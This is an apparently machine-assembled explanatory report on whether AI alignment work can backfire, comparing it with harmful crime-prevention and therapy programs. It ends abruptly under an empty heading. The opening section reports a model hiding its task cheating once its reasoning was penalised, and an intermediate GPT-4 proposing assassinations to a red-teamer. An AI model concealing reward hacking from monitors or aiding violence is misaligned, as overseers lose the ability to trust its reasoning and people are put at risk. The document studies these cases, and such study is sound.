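# Estimating the Chance That AI Alignment Work Backfires

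## What it means for safety work to backfire

AI alignment is the research and engineering that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Most of this work aims to reduce harm, but some of it can increase harm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for cheating on tasks was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, according to the company's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

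An intervention backfires when the outcome its makers wanted to improve turns out worse than in the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention. The effect on risk is R₁ − R₀, where R₁ is the risk with the intervention and R₀ is the risk in the counterfactual. The intervention has backfired if this difference is greater than zero. The sign of an effect is its direction, good or bad. Someone who mistakes a bad effect for a good one, or the reverse, makes a sign error.

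Nobody observes R₀ directly. Using the level of risk before the intervention instead can make a helpful intervention look harmful, or a harmful one look helpful. Suppose a town has 100 road accidents a year and starts a driving course, after which accidents rise to 120. If heavier traffic would have raised them to 150 without the course, the course prevented 30 accidents. Now suppose accidents fall to 90, but a new bypass would have cut them to 70 without the course. The course then backfired by causing 20 accidents, even though the total fell. Before-and-after comparisons are especially weak for AI because so much else changes between one model and the next.

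### Failure, side effects, opportunity cost and misuse

Plain failure means R₁ equals R₀. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how this could happen in alignment. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to do alignment work that makes their systems more useful, so a government that funds such work may only replace what the companies would have done themselves. The government would then have wasted its money without putting anyone in more danger.

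A tolerable side effect is a harm that comes with a larger benefit. A vaccine gives people sore arms, and a chatbot that refuses to help with weapons will also refuse some innocent questions about chemistry. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a side effect is tolerable, because they may weigh the harm and the benefit differently.

Opportunity cost is harder to separate from backfire. In *'Dark logic'*, a paper on harmful public health programs, Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014) describe "opportunity harms", in which an ineffective program takes resources from a more effective one. They exclude these from their definition of harm because the program does not directly hurt the people who receive it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calls a similar loss tremendous harm in an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, a compilation of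 remarks about backfire in AI safety. In Karnofsky's hypothetical example, an alignment method excites people and draws them away from another approach that would have worked, but then does not work itself.

The definition above supports Karnofsky in that case. Opportunity cost compares an intervention with the best available alternative, while backfire compares it with what would have happened without it. If the researchers would otherwise have pursued the approach that works, R₀ is low and the exciting method has backfired. If they would have done something equally useless, the method has failed without backfiring, and the better approach is a missed opportunity.

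The same test applies to misuse by others. If a fraudster uses a safety-trained chatbot that would have been just as useful to them without the training, the training did not add to the harm. Safety work does add to the harm when it makes misuse easier. Guest and colleagues call one version of this the "bad principal problem": if the person an AI system obeys wants to do harm, making the system more obedient helps that person. This extra harm belongs in R₁, and the work has backfired if the extra harm exceeds the risk the work removed elsewhere.

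### Paradoxical effects and harmful externalities

Bonell and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that an intervention can cause. A paradoxical effect, a term they take from pharmacology, is an increase in the outcome the intervention aims to reduce. For example, people who take headache tablets on most days can end up with more headaches. A harmful externality is harm to some other outcome, as when a school sports program makes pupils fitter but some of them break their ankles.

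Whether a harm counts as a backfire or an externality depends on how one states the aim. If Google's penalty was meant only to reduce cheating, the loss of honest reasoning to read was a harmful externality. If it was meant to keep cheating under control, which requires catching it as well as discouraging it, the same loss counts against the aim itself. Almost any backfire can be classed as an externality if the aim is stated narrowly enough. But people who fund alignment work usually want to reduce overall risk from AI, so a harm outside one project's goal often still counts against theirs.

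### Four questions about harm

Arguments about backfire often don't distinguish between the chance that an intervention does any harm, the chance that it does net harm, the expected size of the harm, and whether anyone could have foreseen it. These can differ widely. In an invented example, a team proposes a new safety tool that could have one of three effects on risk, measured in arbitrary points.

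| Outcome | Chance | Risk removed | Risk added | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works cleanly | 70% | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Works, with a drawback | 20% | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Goes wrong | 10% | 0 | 10 | +10 |

The chance of any harm is 30%, since both the drawback and the bad outcome add some risk, but the chance of net harm is 10%. The expected harm is the sum of each harm multiplied by its chance, or 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.2 points. The tool removes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points on average, so on balance it lowers expected risk by 0.6 points and looks worth building.

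If the bad outcome adds 20 points instead of 10, the chance of any harm is still 30% and the chance of net harm is still 10%, but the expected harm rises to 2.2 points, and the tool now raises expected risk by 0.4 points. The tool is then a bad bet even though it has a 90% chance of helping. Naming one way a project might do harm does little to show that it backfires, because almost any ambitious project does some harm.

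Whether a harm could have been foreseen matters for assigning blame and taking precautions, but it doesn't change the size of the harm. Unforeseen harms do distort the estimate, because a harm that nobody has thought of has no row in the table, so the calculation treats its chance as zero.

### Alignment, capabilities and catastrophe

Definitions of alignment differ over whose intentions count. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the goal of alignment as making systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Guest and colleagues define alignment more narrowly, as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. Under the narrower definition, a system that does what a malicious developer intended is well aligned, which is why the bad principal problem can arise.

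Guest and colleagues hope that alignment will reduce two kinds of danger. Accident risk is the risk that a system acts in a way no one intends, for instance by deceiving people in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it. Misuse risk is the risk that a user uses the system for a purpose its developer rejects, such as building a biological weapon. The worst outcome of either is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. There are no past cases from which to estimate how often such a catastrophe occurs.

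Capabilities are what an AI system can do, regardless of what people use it for. In practice they are hard to separate from alignment, because a system that does what its developer wants is also a more useful product. A capabilities externality is an improvement in general capabilities that occurs as a side effect of safety work.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good example of the overlap. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading labs use RLHF, and a major attraction is that it works for qualities that are hard to specify formally, such as helpfulness.

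The effect of RLHF depends heavily on what the raters reward. Guest and colleagues recount that OpenAI gave GPT-4 one round of RLHF for helpfulness and a later round for harmlessness. When a tester posing as an anti-AI radical tried the version between the two rounds, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and gave names and reasons. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version. In one sense, it was better aligned than the model before any RLHF, since it tried harder to do what the user asked, and it was more dangerous for that reason.

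### Three levels at which the sign can differ

Safety work can have good effects at one level and bad effects at another. The levels are the trained model's behavior, the developer's conduct, and the world's total risk from all AI systems in use, including those of rival companies. For example, a company may test less or release sooner because its model seems safer. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar framework, Full-Stack Alignment, which separates the AI system, the organization that deploys it and the surrounding society. Under this framework, a model can behave as intended and still do social harm because the business around it is exploitative.

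In a hypothetical example, a company has built an AI system to run a country's water treatment plants. The plants' current system has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious accident somewhere in the country, and the new one would have a 10% chance. The company would earn $50 million a year from the new system and lose $1 billion in an accident. Its expected loss from accidents would be $100 million a year, so it does not deploy the system.

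The company's alignment team then cuts the system's chance of an accident from 10% to 2%, which is a real improvement in the system itself. The company's expected loss falls to $20 million, well below its earnings, so it releases the system and the plants switch to it. As a result, the country's yearly chance of a serious accident doubles from 1% to 2%.

| Chance of accident with the new system | What the company does | Yearly chance of accident in the country |
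|---|---|---|
| 10% (no alignment work) | Holds it back | 1% |
| 2% (some alignment work) | Releases it | 2% |
| 0.5% (more alignment work) | Releases it | 0.5% |

The company breaks even at 5%, because 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. Between 1% and 5%, it gains from a release that leaves the country less safe. The residents who drink the water bear most of the damage from an accident, and the company's accounts don't include their losses. Guest and colleagues call this region the "dangerous valley", where the system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for society to benefit. The invented case omits any benefits of the new system, such as cheaper water, and counting them would make the valley narrower. As the bottom row of the table shows, more of the same alignment work takes the country out of the valley, so whether the work helps or harms depends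 on how far it gets before the release.

Safety work can also make a model worse while making the world safer. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave so that they can study the failure in the laboratory, and the world may be safer for what they learn. Other safety work, such as testing a finished model for dangerous abilities, does not change the model at all, so it can backfire only through what developers and others do with the results.

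### A published list of mechanisms

AI safety includes policy work and activism as well as alignment. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), a post on the EA Forum, covers this wider field. Schmied does not think that safety work has been net negative so far, but quotes Karnofsky, who doubts that the odds of doing good are much better than even. Schmied also could not find a good list of the downside risks. The table summarizes the post's eight entries. The last column is this report's addition and gives the level at which each harm would first appear.

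| Mechanism | How safety work might do harm | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Bad regulation, conflict between great powers, political polarization, or power in too few or too many hands | World |
| Activism | Campaigners turn people against the cause | World |
| Human takeover | Preventing a takeover by AI makes a takeover by people more likely, which might be worse | World |
| Hostility | Attempts to control humanlike AI make it resentful or less "mentally healthy" | Model |
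| AI welfare | Future AIs may matter morally, and controlling them may wrong them | World |
| False security | Misleading or weak work reassures people, or serves companies as publicity | Developer |
| Culture | Growth and professionalization wear down the field's integrity and judgment | World |
| Faster progress | Research results, trained staff, funding or publicity speed up AI capabilities | World |

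Seven of the eight would first appear outside the trained model, where no test of the model could detect them. Schmied notes, as an example of faster progress, that AI safety activity contributed to varying extents to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Guest and colleagues, who deal only with alignment, also list faster progress and false security. Their bad-principal problem overlaps with Schmied's entry on human takeover, but the dangerous valley has no separate entry on Schmied's list.

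Schmied left out several ways safety work could backfire as unlikely to be major factors, including that caution slows down only the careful developers and that stories of AI doom in the training data shape how models behave. Commenters added that some people might turn to violence because safety arguments had persuaded them that disaster was near, and that attention to AI might draw resources away from work on other threats to humanity. One commenter drew a parallel with computer security, where protective software with privileged access has long given attackers new ways in.

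Another commenter asked whether the list was likely to change much. Schmied answered that people had known of every entry, in principle, for several years, but that there were so many possible considerations that they had probably not found them all.

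## Programs that increased the harm they were meant to prevent

Lists like Schmied's describe how safety work could do harm, but they don't establish whether it has. Crime prevention and psychotherapy have better evidence, because researchers in those fields have often randomly assigned people to a program or a control group. The control group's outcomes estimate what would have happened without the program, so a program has backfired if its participants end up worse off than the control group by more than chance would explain. Researchers call this iatrogenic harm, meaning harm caused by a treatment or program rather than by the problem it addresses.

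### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, men serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison began a program to frighten teenagers away from crime. The teenagers, some already in trouble with the law, visited the prison and listened to an aggressive talk about life inside, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The theory was that someone who has seen what prison is like will try harder to stay out of it. The visits were also cheap. One program in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant, according to *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013), a review of research on such visits.

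A 1979 television documentary about a New Jersey program that took delinquents to visit a prison reported that 16 of 17 had obeyed the law for three months afterward, a success rate of 94%. More than 30 jurisdictions soon copied the program, but the film had no control group. When the criminologist James Finckenauer tested the program in a randomized trial, 59% of the teenagers who visited the prison committed no new offense within six months, compared with 89% of the control group. The teenagers in the film may have differed from those in the trial, but a success rate close to 94% was evidently possible without a visit.

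Petrosino and colleagues found nine trials, dating from 1967 to 1992, that assigned teenagers at random or by a similar method such as alternation. They reported a total of 946 participants, but the sizes they give for the nine trials add up to 1,106. The lower figure seems to leave out the 160 boys in a Texas trial. Seven trials reported the share of each group that re-offended, and the reviewers combined those results using odds ratios.

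The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In a California trial, police arrested 81% of the teenagers in the program group within a year, compared with 67% of the control group. The odds of arrest were therefore 81/19, or about 4.3, in the program group and 67/33, or about 2.0, in the control group. Dividing 4.3 by 2.0 gives an odds ratio of about 2.1. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and a ratio above 1 means more crime in the program group. Odds ratios can make an effect seem larger than it is, since the odds of arrest in California doubled while the share of teenagers arrested rose by only about a fifth.

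| Trial | Participants | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | 3.75 | 1.11 to 12.67 |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 1.51 | 0.61 to 3.77 |
| Michigan, 1979 | 227 | 1.05 | 0.54 to 2.07 |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 1.09 | 0.44 to 2.66 |
| Texas, 1981 | 160 | 1.48 | 0.57 to 3.83 |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | 5.45 | 1.65 to 18.02 |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 2.09 | 0.86 to 5.09 |
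| All seven (fixed effect) | | 1.68 | 1.20 to 2.36 |
| All seven (random effects) | | 1.72 | 1.13 to 2.62 |

The 95% interval is, roughly, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Five of the seven intervals include 1, so most of these trials, taken alone, are consistent with the visits making no difference. But all seven ratios are above 1, and the interval for the combined result excludes 1. In the last two rows, the fixed-effect analysis assumes that every program had the same true effect, while the random-effects analysis allows the effect to vary between programs. (The review's chart gives the fixed-effect ratio as 1.64 instead of 1.68, but the difference is unimportant.) If half of a group of teenagers would have re-offended without a visit, a ratio of about 1.7 means that about 63% would re-offend after one.

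Two of the trials had serious flaws. In New Jersey, only eight of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers assigned them correctly. In the 1979 Michigan trial, the analysis left out teenagers who had not turned up, so the groups compared may no longer have been alike. Petrosino and colleagues repeated the random-effects analysis without these trials. Removing New Jersey lowered the ratio to 1.47 (interval 1.03 to 2.11), removing Michigan raised it to 1.96 (1.25 to 3.08), and removing both gave 1.68 (1.10 to 2.58). The finding of harm doesn't depend on either flawed trial, although without New Jersey the interval only just excludes 1.

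Some results did not show harm. In Virginia, the program group did better than the control group after nine and twelve months, but the researchers had lost track of 42% of the participants by nine months and 55% by twelve. In Texas, boys in the program reported less offending than the control group did, but court records showed no such benefit. The two trials that did not report re-offending rates found little difference between the groups.

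People close to the programs had little chance of noticing the harm. In Illinois, the participants, parents and teachers who responded to surveys all supported the visits, yet 17% of the program group had further contact with the police, compared with 12% of the control group. In California, the program group scored better than the control group on all eight measures of attitude but had more arrests. Attitudes were a surrogate outcome, an easily measured quantity used in place of the one that matters, and judging the California program by them would have made it look helpful.

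The programs continued after the research came out. California officials responded to the bad results by ending the evaluation but keeping the program, which then relied on testimonials from prisoners and participants. In 2003, a year after the first edition of the review, Illinois passed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up prison tours for students at risk of crime. The later television series *Beyond Scared Straight* became the most popular in its channel's history. Some prison staff told the reviewers that the findings did not apply to their own program, and other defenders cited the benefits to the inmates who took part.

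Arnold Shapiro, who produced both the original film and the later series, raised a stronger objection, that no trial was more recent than 1992 and the programs had changed since then. Petrosino and colleagues replied that the results had not improved between 1967 and 1983, but this does not address later programs. They also explained that newer trials are unlikely because public agencies have little reason to pay for research on a program that most experts already consider useless or harmful. Defenders can therefore keep saying that the evidence is out of date.

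### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study tested whether friendship and steady support from an adult outside the family could keep boys out of crime. Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor at Harvard, began planning it in 1935. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) describe in *Cohort Profile* how psychologists sorted 650 boys aged 5 to 13, from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities, into 325 pairs matched on 142 characteristics, from health and intelligence to discipline at home. One boy in each pair entered the program, and the other received no special services.

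Paid counselors visited the boys in the program about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, advised their parents and encouraged them to attend summer camps. Wartime shortages led the organizers to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942, and the program ended in 1945.

The first results were disappointing but not alarming. By 1948, 96 boys in the program had appeared in court, compared with 92 in the control group. By 1956, courts had convicted 107 boys from the program and 95 from the control group of a serious crime. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) reports that the first evaluators thought benefits would probably appear as the boys matured.

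In the 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men, who were by then middle-aged. Two-thirds of those who had been in the program told her that it had helped them, in some cases by keeping them out of trouble. But according to the records, equal numbers of men from the two groups had been convicted, and among those with a criminal record, 78% of the program group had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the control group. Among the men who had died, those from the program had died about six years younger on average. In questionnaires, which fewer than half the men returned, the program group reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness, and 29% had white-collar or professional jobs, compared with 43% of the control group.

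The men's gratitude was probably sincere, since the counselors had been kind to them for years. But McCord needed to compare how their lives went with how they would have gone without the program, which no participant could know.

Later work has made the finding less certain. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, checked death records 72 years after the program ended. In the 235 pairs they could fully trace, 220 men from the program and 210 from the control group had died, a relative risk of 1.05 (interval 0.99 to 1.11). They concluded that the earlier harm to life expectancy had not persisted. However, most of the men had died by then, so the number of deaths could hardly have differed much between the groups. The timing of the deaths is more informative. At any given age, men from the program died at a rate 18% higher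 than the control group, with an interval from 2% lower to 41% higher, which is consistent with either no harm or moderate harm.

The way the groups were formed was also a problem. Welsh and colleagues describe a coin toss for each pair, but Gottfredson reports that staff randomized most of the boys in sets, usually of eight or nine pairs. With fewer separate assignments, the groups were more likely to end up unequal by chance.

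The 1942 cut may have introduced a bias too. According to Gottfredson, staff dropped pairs in which the boy in the program had few needs. Each time, they removed a boy known to be doing well from the program group and his match, who might have been doing well or badly, from the control group. Gottfredson found that the remaining control group had small advantages on 19 of 20 background measures. The 1948 comparison, which avoids this problem by using all 325 original pairs, found no clear harm.

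Cambridge-Somerville is therefore weaker evidence of backfire than Scared Straight. It is good evidence that years of well-liked help failed to reduce crime, but less convincing evidence that the help caused harm.

### Trauma debriefing and school mental health lessons

In 2007 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld published a list of psychological treatments that probably harm some of the people who receive them. The list includes Scared Straight and single-session debriefing after trauma. In a debriefing, a counselor sees people within days of an accident or disaster and asks them to go over what happened and how they felt. The theory was that talking early would prevent lasting distress. Randomized trials did not find this benefit, and in a few of them, people who were debriefed ended up with more symptoms than people who were not. A counselor would have had trouble noticing the harm, because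 most people recover from trauma without treatment, so most clients got better anyway.

Schools now offer much more psychological help than they used to, and many teach universal lessons, given to every student whether or not they have a problem. Foulkes and Stringaris (2023), in *Do no harm*, argue that such lessons may help some teenagers while harming others. They cite a review of anti-bullying programs, some of which taught techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, a treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In some of those studies, students who learned the techniques ended up with more symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, than the control group. A separate trial of lessons based on the same therapy had a similar result.

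Foulkes and Stringaris also discuss MYRIAD, a British trial of mindfulness lessons with 8,376 students. On average, the lessons, which teach students to pay calm attention to the present moment, had no effect on depression. But students who started with more mental health symptoms became slightly more depressed than similar students who had their usual social and emotional lessons. An average effect of zero can therefore hide harm to a minority. Results for subgroups are less reliable than results for a whole trial, though, because they rest on fewer people and because researchers can divide a sample in many ways, so some differences may appear by chance.

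England has more than 3.5 million secondary school students, so lessons that made even 1% of them worse would harm more than 35,000. Foulkes and Stringaris think the number could reach hundreds of thousands. They note that 3% to 10% of patients in clinics get worse during therapy, but acknowledge that some would have got worse anyway.

In a reply published in *RE*, Venturo-Conerly, Osborn and colleagues (2023) agree that lessons can harm some students but argue that the benefits deserve more weight. Most young people with a mental illness receive no treatment, and lessons in schools can reach millions of them cheaply. Several of the reply's authors work for the Shamiri Institute, which developed a program for schools in Kenya. In their research there, 12.42% of participants had clearly worse symptoms of depression after the program than before it, and 11.78% had worse anxiety. They describe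 these rates as lower than in earlier research on clinical patients, but the rates are above the 3% to 10% that Foulkes and Stringaris cite.

Neither set of percentages can show whether the program did net harm, because the reply gives no figure for students who did not take part. If 12% of similar students would have got worse over the same weeks without the program, it did no net harm by this measure. If only 6% would have, the program accounts for about half of the cases in which students got worse.

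Many studies still don't look carefully for harm. *Early interventions for self-harm among children and young people* (Sweetmore, Singleton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies from schools, universities and primary care and found that few monitored or reported harm well. Several studies that did check for harm found none. In one trial, British family doctors wrote to patients who had harmed themselves and invited them to an appointment. This had no clear effect overall but appeared to do harm among people who had harmed themselves for the first time.

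### Why these programs might do harm

A trial can show that a program did harm without showing how. The mechanism matters for predicting whether a new program will backfire, but the evidence from crime prevention is much weaker on mechanisms than on whether harm occurred. AI safety is mostly in the opposite position, with many plausible mechanisms and few measured effects.

The evaluators of Scared Straight did not collect the data needed to test why it caused harm, so the explanations are guesses made afterwards. Petrosino and colleagues initially suspected that the harshest talks by inmates did the most damage, but a 1967 Michigan program that consisted only of tours had one of the largest harmful effects. A team that evaluated a similar program in Oklahoma doubted that a two-hour visit could lead teenagers to commit crimes if it was too short to deter them.

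The theory of deterrence may be wrong. Petrosino and colleagues describe a separate review of 29 trials that compared formal processing in juvenile court with alternatives such as releasing young offenders or referring them to services. Court processing did not deter crime and in some cases increased it. If a real court does not deter teenagers, a prisoner's warning probably won't either. However, a wrong theory would explain only why a program failed to help, not why its participants did worse than teenagers who stayed at home.

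Another explanation is labeling. McCord suggested that boys in the Cambridge-Somerville program might have come to see themselves as people who needed help. McCord also proposed that they had absorbed values that conflicted with those at home, come to depend on the counselors, or formed high expectations that their lives later failed to meet. According to Gottfredson, McCord tested all four ideas as far as the questionnaires allowed and found some support only for the last, since men from the program were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. Foulkes and Stringaris suggest that school lessons could also have a labeling effect, because a student who learns to describe ordinary worry as "anxiety" might begin to avoid whatever causes it. They also suspect that some lessons encourage students to dwell on bad feelings. Some students have said in interviews that focusing on negative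 thoughts made them feel worse, but Foulkes and Stringaris present both mechanisms as speculation.

Some evidence, mostly indirect, suggests that poor delivery can make a program harmful. Gottfredson evaluated a program in South Carolina that randomly assigned 1,161 struggling students to a control group or to extra counseling and tutoring. Among students in their final year, 76% of those who received the help graduated, compared with 42% of the control group. Yet in six of the seven schools, the students who received help had more problem behavior. The clearest harm was a rise in drug use at one school, where the staff could not describe the principles meant to guide their work. This suggests that poor delivery contributed to the harm, but Gottfredson looked for an explanation at that school because its results were bad.

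In a London program meant to reduce exclusions from school, teenagers who attended some sessions, but no more than 75%, reported more exclusions than the control group, according to *London Education and Inclusion Project (LEIP)*. Those who attended nearly all the sessions, or none, did not differ from the control group. Incomplete treatment may have done harm, or teenagers already heading for exclusion may have missed more sessions.

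Researchers have done the most work on deviancy training, in which young people encourage one another's bad behavior, for instance by laughing when someone boasts about breaking a rule. Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999), in *When interventions harm*, argued that programs that bring troubled teenagers together can worsen their behavior in this way. Part of their evidence came from Cambridge-Somerville. As Gottfredson recounts, boys who went to summer camp more than once were more likely to have bad outcomes than their matched partners, by about ten to one, while boys who went only once were not. But the counselors decided who went to camp, and they may have sent the boys who were already struggling.

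Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005), in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, dispute both this interpretation and the wider theory. They point out that most of the boys at the camps were not high-risk, and that the study's bad outcomes included schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which other campers are unlikely to have caused. They also argue that teenagers likely to join such a program already spend many hours a week with delinquent friends, so a group session adds little further influence.

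Weiss and colleagues discuss a 1975 trial in which a juvenile court assigned young offenders to group counseling, individual mentoring, individual tutoring or ordinary probation. Volunteers with little training ran the first three, and each did worse than ordinary probation on one of the four outcomes. Mentoring and tutoring did not bring offenders together, so peer influence cannot explain the harm in those two groups. Weiss and colleagues also ran 18 new statistical tests on combined data from many studies, and 17 did not support the idea that group treatment does harm or that deviancy training is the cause.

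Observations of groups provide more direct evidence. The Adolescent Transitions Program taught self-control to at-risk teenagers in groups. Afterwards, the teenagers reported more smoking than the control group, and their teachers reported more problem behavior. *Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* (Lochman, Boxmeyer and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of those groups that found that deviancy training during unstructured moments predicted both problems. Weiss and colleagues object that breath tests did not confirm a significant rise in smoking and that the researchers had not assigned one of the control groups at random. In after-school programs, Gottfredson's team also observed more deviancy training and more violence during less structured activities, and more adult supervision did not counteract this.

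Lochman and colleagues tested the effect of grouping itself. They recruited 360 aggressive children from 20 schools and randomly assigned each school to deliver the same program either in groups of six or to one child at a time. They followed the children's use of alcohol, tobacco and other drugs until six years after the program. Use rose more slowly among children with poor self-control if they had been taught alone, and among those with better self-control if they had been in a group. This suggests that bringing troubled children together is worse for some of them and better for others, but the study had no untreated children, so it can't establish that the groups did net harm. The dispute over Cambridge-Somerville continues, and Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal-Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, reports support for peer influence as the cause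 of the harm there.

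## How often well-meant interventions do harm

A base rate is how often something happens in a class of comparable past cases. If 4 of 100 similar programs did harm, 4% is a reasonable first guess for the next one, to be adjusted for whatever else is known about it. The hard part is deciding which programs are similar. Someone judging a new program that takes delinquents to visit a prison could compare it with all crime prevention, with other programs for teenagers or with earlier prison visits, and would get a different rate each time. A narrow class is more like the new case but usually contains fewer studies, so its rate is less reliable.

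### A count of harmful crime prevention programs

*When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) was the first systematic count of harmful effects in crime prevention. It used 15 reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that reviews research on social programs. The reviews covered 574 published and unpublished studies with 645 effect sizes, each measuring how far a program group differed from a control group.

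Welsh and Rocque counted an effect as harmful if the program group had significantly more crime or delinquency than the control group. "Significantly" means that a difference that large would be unlikely if the program had no effect. They used a study's overall measure of crime if it had one, and the latest follow-up if there were several. Of the 645 effects, 22 (3.4%) were harmful, 232 (36%) were beneficial and 391 (61%) were not significant. Each harmful effect came from a different study, so about 1 study in 26 had one.

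| Type of program | Effects | Beneficial | Not significant | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Second responder | 15 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 13% |
| Boot camps | 43 | 4 | 34 | 5 | 12% |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 27 | 24 | 4 | 7% |
| Drug courts | 154 | 71 | 78 | 5 | 3% |
| Anti-bullying | 82 | 34 | 47 | 1 | 1% |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy for offenders | 57 | 17 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
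| All 15 types | 645 | 232 | 391 | 22 | 3.4% |

The rate of harm depends heavily on the type of intervention. Boot camps, which put offenders through military-style discipline, had more harmful effects than beneficial ones. So did second responder programs, in which someone visits a household after police have dealt with family violence there. None of the 57 results for offender therapy were harmful. Welsh and Rocque left out ten reviews of measures aimed at places instead of people, such as extra policing in high-crime areas. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 reviews of such measures and found that the large majority reduced crime. Including the ten omitted reviews would probably have lowered the overall rate of harm.

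Fifteen of the 22 harmful results came from unpublished work, mainly dissertations and government reports, so someone who read only journals would have missed those 15. This doesn't prove that journals reject harmful results, because many of the studies that found benefits may be unpublished too.

The 3.4% figure could overestimate how often these programs do harm. Welsh and Rocque coded 19 of the 22 studies as not assigning people at random, so the program and control groups may have differed from the start. Also, even if none of the programs had any effect, about 2.5% of the results, or 16 of 645, would look significantly harmful by chance.

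The count could also be too low. Only two of the seven Scared Straight trials count as harmful under this rule, although all seven pointed towards harm and the combined result was significant. The count omits Cambridge-Somerville and the Adolescent Transitions Program because none of the 15 reviews included them. Welsh and Rocque also excluded a Montreal program for disruptive boys. Three years after it ended, mothers of boys in the program reported more delinquency than mothers of boys in the control group, but longer follow-ups found no harm.

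### Why other fields report higher rates

*Scoping review* (Guzman-Holst, Streckfuss Davis and colleagues, 2025) looked for harm in school programs that taught mindfulness or techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy. Of 112 programs, 10 (9%) had at least one negative outcome, such as more anxiety or lower well-being than in the control group. The better studies, those with a low risk of bias, reported negative outcomes much more often (5 of 15, or 33%) than those with some risk (4 of 30) or a high risk (2 of 75).

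Andrews and Foulkes (2024), in *Debate*, cite the one-third figure in arguing that schools should stop giving such lessons to every student. They acknowledge that negative effects alone would not necessarily justify stopping the lessons, but they also argue that the benefits are small and short-lived. The figure comes from only five papers, two of which report on the same trial, MYRIAD.

The figure also depends on a broad definition of a negative outcome. A program counts if any one outcome is worse, among all students or only in a subgroup. One trial measured 14 outcomes in 251 American students. It counts because students in the program had more difficulty with goal-directed behavior, one part of an emotion regulation scale. Suppose a program has no effect, and each of 14 independent outcomes has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse by luck. The chance that at least one does is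 1 − 0.975¹⁴, or about 30%. Real outcomes are correlated, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 2.5%. The better studies may have found more harm because they measured it more carefully, or because they reported more outcomes and subgroups.

Whether a program counts as harmful can also depend on when its effects are measured. In a large Australian trial of therapy-based lessons, students in the program had slightly more emotional problems than the control group after six and twelve months. Guzman-Holst and colleagues count this as a negative outcome but list no such difference at 18 months. Welsh and Rocque used the latest result, so they would probably not have counted it.

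Harm rates for psychotherapy usually measure the share of patients harmed instead of the share of programs that do harm. *Adverse event assessment in a parenting programme* (Frantz, Foran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by the psychiatrist Michael Linden that 3% to 15% of patients have adverse reactions, such as new symptoms, changes in family relationships or sick leave. Therapy could cause a bad reaction in 10% of patients and still help patients on average.

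Frantz and colleagues distinguish adverse reactions, which the treatment causes, from adverse events, problems that arise during treatment for any reason. In their trial of a parenting program in southeastern Europe, 10% of participants reported an adverse event after the first session, but the researchers judged that the program had caused none of these events.

A rate of harm can mislead without a control group. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018) combined 18 studies that compared therapy with a control condition. In the median study, 4% of therapy patients got worse, but across all 18, therapy patients had a 61% lower risk of getting worse than patients in the control groups. Only 6% of trials reported how many patients got worse, so these 18 may not be typical.

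Estimates of harm also depend on how much worse someone must get to be counted. In *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2021) estimated that 6% of young people in therapy got worse, compared with 13% in control groups, counting only changes too large to be measurement error. A reply, *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, adjusted the scores for measurement error and counted any worsening, which raised the figures to 19% and 36%. The rate in therapy roughly tripled but was still about half the rate in the control groups.

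These methods can give very different results for the same intervention. Suppose a course of school lessons makes the average student slightly happier but makes boys slightly more anxious, and 5% of students finish with clearly worse symptoms than they started with. If happiness is the main outcome, Welsh and Rocque's method would not count the course as harmful. Guzman-Holst and colleagues would count it as harmful if the result for boys was significant. A study of how many students got worse would report 5%, whether or not the lessons were the cause.

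### Programs that have already worked once

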